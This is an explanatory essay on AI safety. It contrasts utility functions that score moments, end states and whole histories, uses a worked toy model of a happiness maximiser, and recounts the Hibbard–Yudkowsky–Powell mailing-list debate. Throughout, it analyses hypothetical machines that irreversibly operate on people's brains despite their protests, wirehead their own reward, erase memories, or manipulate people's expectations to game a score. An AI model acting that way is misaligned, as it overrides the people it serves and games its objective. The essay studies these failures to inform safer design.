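# Static and dynamic utility functions, and the AI that would freeze people in a state of pleasure

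## What a utility function can be about: moments, end results and whole histories

A well-known argument in AI safety concerns a very capable machine whose only goal is to make people as happy as possible. The machine searches for the happiest condition a person can be in. Any change from that condition would make the person less happy, so the machine keeps people in it permanently or makes them repeat the same blissful minute over and over. Its designers didn't want this outcome, but no other future scores higher on the measure they wrote.

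Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the machine is scoring. A goal can concern single moments, the end result or the whole history of events, and machines with different kinds of goal may behave quite differently.

### Utility functions and maximisers

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the products. The total is the action's expected utility. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

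The usual case for describing rational agents this way rests on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944. They set four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome some probability. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, then some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it still does after the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both (independence). An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

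Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to assign utilities to outcomes. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. For example, if the best possible evening is a concert and the worst is a trip to the dentist, and a person would give up a quiet night at home only for a gamble with at least a 70% chance of the concert, the quiet night has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

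All of this takes the outcomes as given. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework, outcomes "could be anything", including sums of money, goods and events, according to EconPort's university handbook page *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*. An outcome may therefore be a world-state, a complete description of the world at one moment. It may also be a trajectory, a whole sequence of world-states and actions over time, which many writers call a history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply the theorem to trajectories without further assumptions.

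An agent can therefore be rational in the theorem's sense without caring about moments. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) points out that no theorem of this family requires utility to be defined over world-states rather than world-trajectories. Ngo gives an example of a goal that no snapshot could capture: writing a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single instant doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the author succeeded, because records get lost and people forge them. Another example, which Ngo credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. Playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest would not achieve that goal.

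Shah acknowledges in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the theorem constrains very little when outcomes are whole histories, since any behaviour then maximises some utility function. The theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are snapshots, but he thinks snapshots leave out part of what people care about.

### Scoring one short life

Suppose a life lasts five days, and someone rates the happiness of each day from 0 to 10. The ratings are 3, 7, 2, 6 and 8.

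An *end-state utility* depends only on how the world is at some final time. If that time is the fifth day, this life scores 8, and would still score 8 if the first four days had been wretched. A *summed momentary utility* rates each moment separately and adds the ratings, which gives 26. In a *history-dependent utility*, the worth of a moment can depend on what came before or after it. One simple rule, among endlessly many, counts a day at half its rating if the previous day had the same rating. No two consecutive days here have the same rating, so the life again scores 26.

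The scores come apart when a maximiser has other lives to choose from:

| The five days | End-state | Summed momentary | History-dependent (repeats count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2, 6, 8 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| 8, 7, 8, 7, 8 | 8 | 38 | 38 |

The three lives are equally good under the end-state score. The best choice under the summed score is to take the one good day and hold it, which is a small version of the frozen-pleasure argument. The history-dependent score ranks the held life last, as one might hope, but it ranks the flickering life first, because a rule that looks back only one day does not distinguish variety from going back and forth. Designers can use a history-dependent score to favor a varied life, but they still have to specify what they mean by variety.

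Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, describe a worse case of going back and forth. Their robot nanny gets 0.5 for a world in which it has rescued a baby and −0.2 for a world in which the baby is in the water. Pushing the baby in and pulling it out again therefore adds 0.3 each time, and the robot can repeat this as often as it likes. Averaging the scores instead of adding them does not fix the problem, because a single rescue averages 0.15 and so does a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue, so the robot loses nothing by pushing the baby back in. To penalize the push, one of the replacement rules they propose, called "blame", has to score the sequence as a whole. It gives 0 to the single rescue and −0.1 to the longer sequence.

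### Why a sum over time causes confusion

A summed momentary utility assigns one number to a whole trajectory, so it is formally a function of the trajectory, just as a history-dependent utility is. But it scores each moment separately, so the total stays at 26 whatever order the five days come in. When an author says machines ought to care about trajectories and a critic replies that every sum of rewards is already defined on trajectories, both can be right without addressing each other's point.

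The terms used in the literature can be confusing. Ngo's definition of utility over world-states gives each state a fixed value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there on, so it is a sum over time. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful. Shah's "snapshots" could mean one final snapshot or many added together. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, makes the distinction that matters for the frozen-pleasure argument, between a creature that cares about "whole delicate histories and relationships" and one that adds up successes, each defined at its own moment.

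Discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, complicates the shuffle test because it makes the total depend on the order of the moments. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give an example in which each step counts half as much as the step before it. The rewards 1, 2, 3 then add up to 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75, while 3, 2, 1 add up to 4.25. Order matters here only because each moment is weighted by when it occurs, and the rating of a moment still doesn't depend on the moments around it.

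Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with a numerical reward, often attaches the reward to a transition from one state to the next rather than to a state. Suppose the reward is the *change* in happiness from each day to the next. In the five-day life, those changes are +4, −5, +4 and +2. They add up to 5, the last day's rating minus the first's, because the ratings in between cancel. The sum of rewards over time is therefore an end-state utility, apart from a constant set by the first day's rating.

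Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh order these possibilities by how strong the conditions on an agent's preferences must be. Under the four original conditions alone, each trajectory can have a utility unrelated to that of any other. If the agent can also ignore the past when it compares futures, each step contributes a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger condition removes the multiplier, so the utility is the plain sum of rewards. Under a still stronger condition, only the start and the end count, and the utility is the difference derived in the last paragraph.

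Adding up rewards is therefore a substantial assumption about what matters, though it is now standard. In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats goals as preferences over histories and examines when a reward can express them. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), it found that a reward that depends only on the current situation can do so if and only if the preferences meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", which restricts how they treat time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this as a reason to stay open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. A designer can often bring history back in by enlarging the state, for example by storing a diary of past days in it.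 But the reward then depends on the diary, so a machine that can forge the diary can get the reward without those days having happened.

### Two meanings of "static"

In the frozen-pleasure problem, "static" and "dynamic" describe what a utility function evaluates. A static function rates each moment by itself, while a dynamic one gives weight to the order of moments and the relations between them.

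People also use "static" and "dynamic" to describe whether the utility function itself stays the same over time. A function that does change is better called a *changing objective*, because what a function values is a separate question from whether it changes. "Every generation should discover something its parents did not know" is a dynamic goal, and a machine could hold it unaltered for a million years. A machine whose owners reset it each January to maximise some new quantity, moment by moment, has a changing objective made up of static functions. In any given year it could still try to find the best moment and keep the world in it.

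People can easily confuse whether a utility function is fixed with what it evaluates. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an essay that doubts whether real intelligent systems have unchangeable goals, describes its target as "a single fixed utility function over states". "Fixed" means that the objective doesn't change, while "over states" specifies what the function evaluates, and an agent could have either property without the other. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and he mentions blackmail and brain damage as things that might alter it. He still expects a very capable system to protect its function, because the more power it has to carry out its goals, the more it would lose if they changed. If he is right, a badly chosen static function in a powerful machine would be unlikely to change on its own.

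### Stillness, loops and unvarying lives

"Freezing people in a state of pleasure" can mean at least three things, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. The machine might hold bodies or brains motionless in their most pleasant configuration. It might run one experience in a loop, with each repetition feeling as fresh as the first. Or it might arrange an unvarying life, in which people wake, eat and talk, and time passes normally, but every day is pleasant in the same way. In any of these versions, the machine might also replace people with artificial minds that need fewer resources to please.

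An obvious objection is that happiness is a process that takes time, because neurons have to fire and signals have to travel. A brain stopped at its happiest instant would no longer feel happy. On this view, a machine that maximised happiness would never freeze anyone, because it would score zero for doing so.

This is a good objection to literal stillness. It still holds if a world-state records where each particle is heading as well as where it is. Nothing can stay in a state like that, because a moving particle is somewhere else an instant later. The most a machine could do is bring the brain back to the same state over and over.

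The objection that feelings take time doesn't apply to a machine that brings the same state back over and over, because that is a loop. If a feeling needs a second to happen, the machine can rate seconds instead of instants, find the best second and replay it, and all the neurons still fire. An unvarying life is even less like being frozen, because it consists entirely of ordinary processes. A mind running as software is a harder case. A computer might calculate the same next step from the same current step indefinitely, and it is unclear whether anyone would be feeling anything.

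The objection also assumes that the machine's score measures experience. If the designers instead scored something that usually accompanies happiness, such as a certain pattern of brain chemistry, a motionless brain with the right chemistry could get the maximum score.

### Specification failure, goal misgeneralisation and wireheading

A *specification failure* occurs when pursuing an objective exactly as written leads to something its designers did not want. The usual frozen-pleasure story is an example, whether the designers chose a bad stand-in for happiness or measured happiness well but forgot that they also wanted other things.

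*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system trained on a sound objective learns a different goal that fits the training situations equally well. If the people who were living well in the training examples were always also feeling pleasure, a system might learn to pursue pleasure, even though there was no mistake in the objective its designers gave it.

*Wireheading* means producing pleasure or reward directly, in the brain or in the reward channel, without the events that normally cause it. A machine can wirehead people by stimulating their brains, or wirehead itself by seizing control of its own reward signal. Shah traces the second kind to designs that add up reward over all time steps regardless of how it came about. He cites Daniel Dewey's argument that the problem goes away if the machine evaluates any proposed change to itself by the standards it holds before the change. This remedy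 keeps the machine from subverting its own goal, but it doesn't protect people if that goal is their pleasure, because stimulating their brains would still meet the machine's original standards.

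## A small worked model: when maximising happiness ends in one fixed state

A toy model with five states is enough to show when a happiness maximiser freezes people and when it leaves them alone. The numbers are invented, but readers can check the sums by hand and change one assumption at a time.

In the model, a machine looks after a group of people and decides what they do at each step. Normally they cycle through working, eating and seeing friends, and each activity gives 6 units of happiness. At any point the machine can instead operate on everyone's brain. The operation is irreversible and takes one step, which scores −10 because it hurts. Afterwards people are in a state of bliss that gives 9 units per step, and the machine can keep them there indefinitely.

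### Adding up happiness

Suppose the machine maximises the sum of happiness over *T* steps. Ordinary life gives 6*T*. Operating at once gives −10 for the first step and 9 for each of the remaining *T* − 1 steps, for a total of 9*T* − 19. This is more than 6*T* when 3*T* > 19, so the machine operates if *T* is at least 7.

| Steps | Ordinary life | Operate at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 26 |
| 6 | 36 | 35 |
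| 7 | 42 | 44 |
| 20 | 120 | 161 |
| 100 | 600 | 881 |

If the machine is going to operate at all, it does best to operate immediately, because each step of delay yields 6 units instead of 9. Even if the bliss gave only 6.1 units a step, the operation would still give a higher total from 162 steps on.

Now suppose time never ends, but each step counts only a fraction γ (gamma, the discount factor) as much as the step before. Ordinary life is worth 6 + 6γ + 6γ² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − γ). Operating at once is worth −10 + 9γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ reduces the comparison to 6 against −10 + 19γ, so the machine operates if γ is above 16/19, or about 0.84. If a step is a day, a machine below that threshold would have to discount the future very steeply, giving a day one week away less than a third of the weight of today.

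With endless time and no discounting, both sums are infinite and the machine can't compare them. It can instead compare long-run averages. Bliss averages 9 and ordinary life averages 6, and the pain of the operation disappears because averaging spreads it over infinitely many steps.

The result changes if bliss is exhausting. Suppose people need a step of recovery, worth 1 unit, after every step of bliss. The two steps average 5, which is less than 6, so the machine never operates, whatever its horizon or discount factor. But if people can stay in bliss for two steps before recovering, the three steps give 9, 9 and 1, an average of about 6.3, and the operation is worthwhile over a long enough period. The machine would then move people through a repeating three-step cycle instead of holding them in one state.

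### The best cycle

All of these cases follow from one general result about worlds that have a finite number of states and are deterministic, meaning that every action has a single certain outcome. An agent gets the highest possible long-run average reward by travelling to the cycle of states with the best average and going round it forever. Computer scientists call this cycle the maximum mean cycle, and it can be a single frozen state, which counts as a cycle of length one.

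An agent that always does the same thing in the same state must eventually return to a state it has already visited, because there are only finitely many states. It then repeats the same loop forever, so its long-run average is the loop's average. Varying its behaviour from visit to visit wouldn't help, because any long route breaks up into loops plus a short leftover piece, and no loop averages more than the best one. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the best loop never has to pass through the same state twice. A loop that does consists of smaller loops, and the best of those averages at least as much as the whole.

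The computer scientist Richard Karp published an efficient way to find the best average in 1978. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives it in the form needed here. Pick a starting state, and let *n* be the number of states. Let *D*ₗ(*v*) be the largest total reward on any route of exactly *l* moves from the start to state *v*. The best average is then

max over *v* of [ min over *l* < *n* of (*D*ₙ(*v*) − *D*ₗ(*v*)) / (*n* − *l*) ].

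In the model *n* is 5, every route starts at work, and each state's happiness is counted on arrival. The best five-move route to bliss scores −10 + 36 = 26, while the best routes of four, three and two moves score 17, 8 and −1. Subtracting each of these from 26 and dividing by the number of extra moves gives 9/1, 18/2 and 27/3, so the answer for bliss is 9. For seeing friends, the best routes score 30 after five moves and 12 after two, which gives (30 − 12)/3 = 6. No other state gives more than 6, so 9 is the best average in this world.

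Karp's method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of states times the number of possible moves. Madani (2013), in *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs*, showed that value iteration, a simpler procedure, also finds a best cycle. It repeatedly updates each state's value to that of its best next move, and an optimal cycle forms after at most about *n*² rounds.

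The best plan may be hard for a particular learning method to find. Howard's policy iteration, a standard method, evaluates the current plan and then improves the action in every state at once. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) built deterministic worlds with at most four actions per state in which this method moves through an exponentially long series of slightly better cycles. Its average reward stays below half the maximum throughout. A variant that changes only the most promising action each time reaches the best cycle far sooner. A machine whose objective favours a frozen state can therefore spend a very long time doing something else.

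The best-cycle result also shows when freezing is the best choice. If the machine can reach the highest-scoring state and hold it, no other cycle can do better, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If it can't hold that state, the best cycle may be longer, and its length is limited only by the number of states. When a "state" describes an entire civilisation, a cycle could take longer than the present age of the universe, and the people in it might never notice that anything repeats. So to conclude that a maximiser of summed happiness would give people monotonous lives, we must also assume that a very good moment can be held, or repeated after a short interval.

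### Scoring only the end

If the machine counts only happiness at the last step, it performs the operation whenever it has at least two steps, because ending in bliss scores 9 and ending in ordinary life scores 6. A machine that sums happiness over every step would perform it only with at least seven steps. The end-state score leaves out the pain of the operation, so the first machine would still perform it if it caused 10,000 units of pain instead of 10.

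The machine's score also doesn't depend on when it operates. If it has 100 steps, it scores 9 whether it operates at step 1 or step 99. Waiting until step 99 would give people 98 ordinary steps first, but those steps add nothing to the score, so even a slight chance of losing the opportunity to operate would make the machine operate immediately.

A long-run average is also unaffected by any one-off loss or any finite delay before the machine reaches the best cycle. A machine that maximises a sum over a fixed period takes both into account.

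### Penalising repetition

A designer might try to prevent freezing by penalising repetition. Suppose the machine loses 4 units whenever a state repeats the previous one, a crude stand-in for boredom. The first step of bliss still gives 9, but every later step gives 5, so ordinary life again scores higher than staying in bliss.

If we add a second bliss state that differs from the first only in its background tune, the machine can alternate between the two, scoring 9 at every step and never incurring the penalty. Extending the penalty to any state visited in the last three steps makes things worse. The machine can still avoid it by using four tunes instead of two, but work, eating and seeing friends each recur every three steps, so the penalty now applies to ordinary life and lowers its score to 2.

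Yun and colleagues suggest a more general requirement, which they call redundancy. Each time a sequence of states repeats, it should change the total score by less than it did the time before. This would apply to the alternating tunes, because the machine keeps repeating the same pair. It would apply equally to a repeated cycle of work, food and friends, so the designer still has to specify what counts as variety.

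### Turning histories into states

The utility function can still be described as static, although the repetition penalty seems to make it dynamic. The designer can enlarge the state, as with the diary of past days, so that each state is a pair of the previous activity and the current one. The pair (work, eat) then scores 6, (bliss, bliss) scores 5, and (bliss with the first tune, bliss with the second tune) scores 9. Each pair has a fixed score that depends on nothing outside it. The machine behaves exactly as before under this description.

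The same trick works for any memory of fixed length. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) uses it for scores that depend on the last *r* symbols in a sequence. Every possible block of *r* symbols becomes one point in a graph, and Karp's method then finds the best cycle. With *k* symbols, the number of operations grows in proportion to *k* to the power 2*r* + 1. The model with two bliss states has six states, so a two-step memory would take on the order of 6⁵, or 7,776, operations, and a ten-step memory on the order of 20 quadrillion.

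The best-cycle result therefore applies to every history-dependent utility function with a limited memory. In a finite deterministic world, no such function can make endless variety score higher on average than the best loop, but it can change which loop is best. With one bliss state, the repetition penalty made ordinary life the best loop, and with two bliss states it made the alternating tunes the best.

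A utility function can instead depend on the whole past. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) defines utility on an agent's full history of actions and observations, which can be of any length. One could still call each history a state, but the history gets longer at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state and there is no cycle. One example would be a rule that gave points only for experiences nobody had had before. Under this rule, a loop could not earn points indefinitely. In a finite world, though, the new experiences would eventually run out, and every possible future would then score the same, including a frozen one.

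### Rewarding improvement

Perhaps the machine should be rewarded for making people happier than they were, instead of for keeping them at a high level, so that its reward at each step is the change in happiness since the previous step. It then gets 0 at every step of ordinary life. If people start with a happiness of 6, it gets −16 for the operation, +19 for the first step of bliss, and 0 for every later step of bliss.

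Without discounting, the levels in between cancel, as they did in the five-day life, and the total is 3, the last level minus the first. A designer who rewarded improvement in the hope of keeping people's lives changing has therefore written an end-state utility by accident. The machine will operate if it has at least two steps, and the timing doesn't affect its total.

Discounting changes this, because the terms no longer cancel exactly. Let *D* be the discounted sum of the happiness levels themselves, *L*₁ + γ*L*₂ + γ²*L*₃ and so on. In the discounted sum of changes, the levels being added come to *D*. The levels being subtracted are the same ones shifted by a step, with the starting level *L*₀ in front, so they come to *L*₀ + γ*D*. The total is

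*D* − (*L*₀ + γ*D*) = (1 − γ)*D* − *L*₀.

Because 1 − γ and *L*₀ are the same for every plan, ranking plans by discounted improvement gives the same order as ranking them by discounted happiness. In the model, the operation is worth −16 + 19γ and ordinary life is worth 0, so the machine operates when γ is above 16/19, the same threshold as before.

These results depend on the machine losing as much for a fall in happiness as it gains for an equal rise. If only gains count, the operation earns 19, although people end up just 3 units happier than they started. The recovery from the painful dip now counts as a gain, so a deeper dip would earn more. If the machine can also make people miserable, at level 0, and then return them to bliss, it earns 9 every second step by switching them between the two indefinitely, and nothing by keeping them in bliss. Their average happiness while switching would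 be 4.5, lower than in their ordinary life before the machine intervened.

### Happiness as surprise

So far the model has treated happiness as a fixed property of each state. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a definition on which no state could keep anyone happy by itself. They treat reward as pleasure and happiness as the difference between how well things are going and how well the agent expected them to go:

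happiness = *r* + γ*V*(new) − *V*(old).

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and *V* is its estimate, made before and after the latest step, of all the discounted reward still to come. They divide the difference into "payout", meaning reward beyond what the agent expected, and "good news", meaning a better outlook. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

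With a discount factor of 0.9 and the operation left out, someone who expects ordinary life to continue forever estimates the future at 60. If they suddenly enter bliss and understand that it will last, their estimate rises to 90, and their happiness at that step is 9 + 0.9 × 90 − 60 = 30. At the next step it is 9 + 0.9 × 90 − 90 = 0, and it stays at 0 from then on. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, since good and bad luck cancel out, and that in a deterministic world its happiness is exactly zero.

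On this definition, holding people in bliss achieves nothing after the first step, but the definition is still not a safe target for a maximiser. Daswani and Leike observe that an agent could be happy at every step if it fixed its expectations low enough and never updated them, though it would no longer act sensibly. A machine in charge of other people could fix their expectations in the same way. If they always expected nothing, ordinary life would give them a pleasant surprise worth 6 at every step. The machine could also replace the frozen state with a loop, erasing people's memories after the first step of bliss and then surprising them again. It would score 30 for each surprise, as long as the score ignored the erasing itself.

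It is also uncertain whether human happiness works this way. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between certain payoffs and gambles and reported how happy they felt. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, while a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward reached 0.59. They call the result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so surprise and reward were nearly the same and hard to separate in the data.

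### Bliss in economics

Economists have used the same mathematics since Ramsey (1928) asked, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that enjoyments at different times can be calculated independently and added, and he called the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment "Bliss". Because undiscounted sums over endless time may not converge (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2019), Ramsey minimised the total shortfall from Bliss instead. In the worked model, operating at once gives a total shortfall of 19, each step of delay adds 3, and the shortfall from ordinary life grows without limit. Ramsey likewise concluded that a nation must save enough to reach Bliss or keep approaching it.

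Later economists proved turnpike theorems, named after a comparison between long-run growth and a fast toll road that is worth a detour on any long journey. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, explain that the best plan approaches a particular steady state, stays near it for most of the available time and may leave it towards the end. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, add that this steady state typically solves a static problem, that of finding the best condition that can sustain itself. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) gives a version for finite decision problems, in which the best action with enough steps left (seven, in the model) is also a best action with endless time. Even after Ramsey's nation reaches Bliss, people go on working and consuming at a constant rate, which is closer to an unvarying life than to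 a frozen one.

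## Bill Hibbard's machine trained on human happiness

The worked model gave its machine a happiness score for every state, but a real machine would have to find out how happy people are. In 2001 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison proposed a way to build a machine that could do this. Five years later, a critic on a mailing list told him that such a machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard rejected the objection, but in 2012 he conceded a similar point and replaced his design.

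### Love instead of laws

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling machines with laws like those Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction. Laws are always ambiguous, and Hibbard worried that a super-intelligent machine would search them for loopholes as a lawyer does. He instead wanted to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans.

Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into a more intelligent machine, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. This second machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, which would let it plan ahead.

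Hibbard saw a danger in reducing everyone's happiness to one number. If one person's happiness is 8 and another's is 2, the average is 5, and it rises to 8 if the second person dies. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He gave no similar warning about a machine that keeps unhappy people alive and changes them to make them happier.

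### Euphoria and mannequins

Hibbard's most persistent critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group that researched the safety of very capable machines. In December 2002 he told Hibbard on the SL4 mailing list that a simple system driven by reward and punishment would break down once it could modify itself. It would delete its reinforcement mechanism, which could only make its current goals less likely to succeed. Hibbard (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, replied that Yudkowsky had a crude learner in mind. He argued that a good learner needs a simulation of the world to work out which actions led to which later rewards, and that it can use the same simulation to reason about people's long-term happiness.

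In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy the machine's reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people. Drugged people really would feel pleasure, so a machine could produce this outcome even if it measured pleasure perfectly. The mannequins would feel nothing, and would earn a reward only if the machine counted their expressions as human happiness.

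Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered both by saying that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and linked unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple reward for him, but that he has never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

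The example shows that a simple reward is compatible with decent behaviour. But Hibbard presumably has other reasons not to drug his wife, and his machine wouldn't have any. In his 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he wanted human happiness to be the only value behind a machine's outward behaviour.

In that paper, Hibbard also gave up hard-wired recognition. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised. A second set would learn how to act, rewarded by happiness as the first set defined it. Hibbard called the old recognition "static" and the new one "dynamic", meaning that the machine would keep updating its criterion. This is a changing objective rather than a dynamic utility function.

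A year later, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard specified that machines should value expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people find happiness when they have a purpose outside their own pleasure, but not when they chase pleasure. He also called it absurd to suppose that humans could recognise one another's happiness more accurately than a superintelligence could.

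### The pleasure centres

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether a machine built on it would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also make it recognize human expressions better than any person can, and that it would not mistake a smiley face for a human one. Hibbard (2006) summarized the dispute publicly in *Reply to AIRisk*, where he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a person.

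Yudkowsky (2006), replying on the same thread, said that Hibbard was imagining a machine that reviews its own code and rejects any that does the wrong thing. But the machine is the code, so nothing separate from the code can object. Early on, the machine can't make molecular faces, so its trainers have no occasion to correct it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, the trainers' frowns count for very little against so many smiling faces.

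Hibbard then asked for a fairer test. If Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning could produce intelligence but never friendliness, he should show it for a machine that met six conditions, which Hibbard (2006), in an exchange with Robin Lee Powell, repeats in full:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as humans evolve.
2. It counts people who have died at the lowest possible happiness.
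3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
5. It builds models of every human and of what makes each one happy in the long term.
6. It builds models of how people's interactions affect their happiness.

Powell, another participant in the discussion, answered that this machine would still fail immediately, because it would work out where people's pleasure centres were and "just leave them on". Powell's machine can tell living people from drawings or dolls, but it makes them feel as much pleasure as they can and then has no reason to change anything. This is essentially the frozen-pleasure argument.

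Most of the conditions don't affect Powell's case. The second fixes the fault Hibbard had found in averages. With 0 as the lowest score, the death of the unhappier person in the earlier example now lowers the average from 5 to 4. This doesn't rule out Powell's outcome, because people with their pleasure centres switched on are still alive. The third condition removes the reward for breeding more people, but the average is still highest when everyone is at the maximum, which is where Powell's machine puts them.

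The fourth condition would make the machine attend to miserable people first, but permanent pleasure would end their misery as well as anything could. Extra weight on unhappiness counts against a painful operation, but doesn't rule it out. In the worked model, if the weight of the pain is doubled, the machine still operates when the future is long enough, though the minimum rises from 7 steps to 10.

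The fifth and sixth conditions give the machine knowledge. A thorough model of what makes people happy would include the pleasure centres, and a model of human relationships would matter little once nobody's happiness depended on anyone else. That leaves the first condition, whose effect depends on what the machine recognises as happiness.

### Long-term life satisfaction

Hibbard replied to Powell that there is a kind of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy. He pointed to his 2005 paper and to psychologists' distinction between hedonic well-being, which is about pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, which is about living well. Powell answered that leaving the pleasure centres on *is* long-term life satisfaction, and that if it isn't, the machine could do the same to the "satisfaction centers".

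Powell took satisfaction to be a condition of the brain, which a machine could produce directly, while Hibbard took it to be something other people can recognise in how a person lives. Hibbard wrote that we call people satisfied when they are physically and socially active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation. Most people wouldn't recognise satisfaction in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on, so the machine wouldn't recognise it either.

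If the machine really scores lives in Hibbard's sense, and people stay as they are now, its scoring rules out Powell's outcome. It also rules out literal stillness and a short loop of ecstasy, because neither contains any work or conversation. But it allows an unvarying life. A person could exercise, meet friends, do valued work and talk about interesting things in much the same way every day for ten thousand years, and each day would include everything on Hibbard's list.

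Specifying "long-term" happiness doesn't help much. In the 2004 paper, Hibbard wanted machines to give heavy weight to long-term happiness so that they wouldn't supply immediate pleasure that led to later misery. This counts against a drug with a bad aftermath, but if the pleasure lasts, a heavier weight on the long term makes the machine more likely to operate, as in the worked model.

Hibbard also argued that Powell obviously wouldn't switch on anyone's pleasure centres permanently, and that the machine would understand people as well as Powell did. He asked why it would then do something that Powell could see people didn't want. Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want", whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a large part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

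That reply gives people's objections some weight, but only as one more sign of unhappiness, whereas Powell wanted a person's refusal to be decisive. The machine would count a protest as a negative, much like the −10 for the operation in the worked model, and later happiness can outweigh it. Someone who protests before the operation and is then radiantly content for centuries has expressed far more happiness than unhappiness.

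Continuous relearning doesn't settle it either. Hibbard added it because people's expressions of happiness may change as they evolve. In the 2004 version, the machine learns what happiness is from the agreement of the people it currently recognises. People today would say that permanent stimulation isn't happiness, but after the operation they might well say that it is, and the machine would update its criterion to match. A machine that can predict this has a reason to perform the operation if it scores the future by the criterion it will have then, and a reason not to if it uses its current one. Hibbard didn't specify in 2006 which criterion the machine would use.

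### Telling things apart and classifying them

In his second reply, Yudkowsky (2006) compared the six conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and returned to the smiley faces instead of discussing them. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since any program can tell two different images apart by comparing their pixels. The question was whether it would class one as happiness and the other not, and the images don't contain that information.

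Yudkowsky developed the point two years later in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he retells a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and the network then classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and that the story may not be true.

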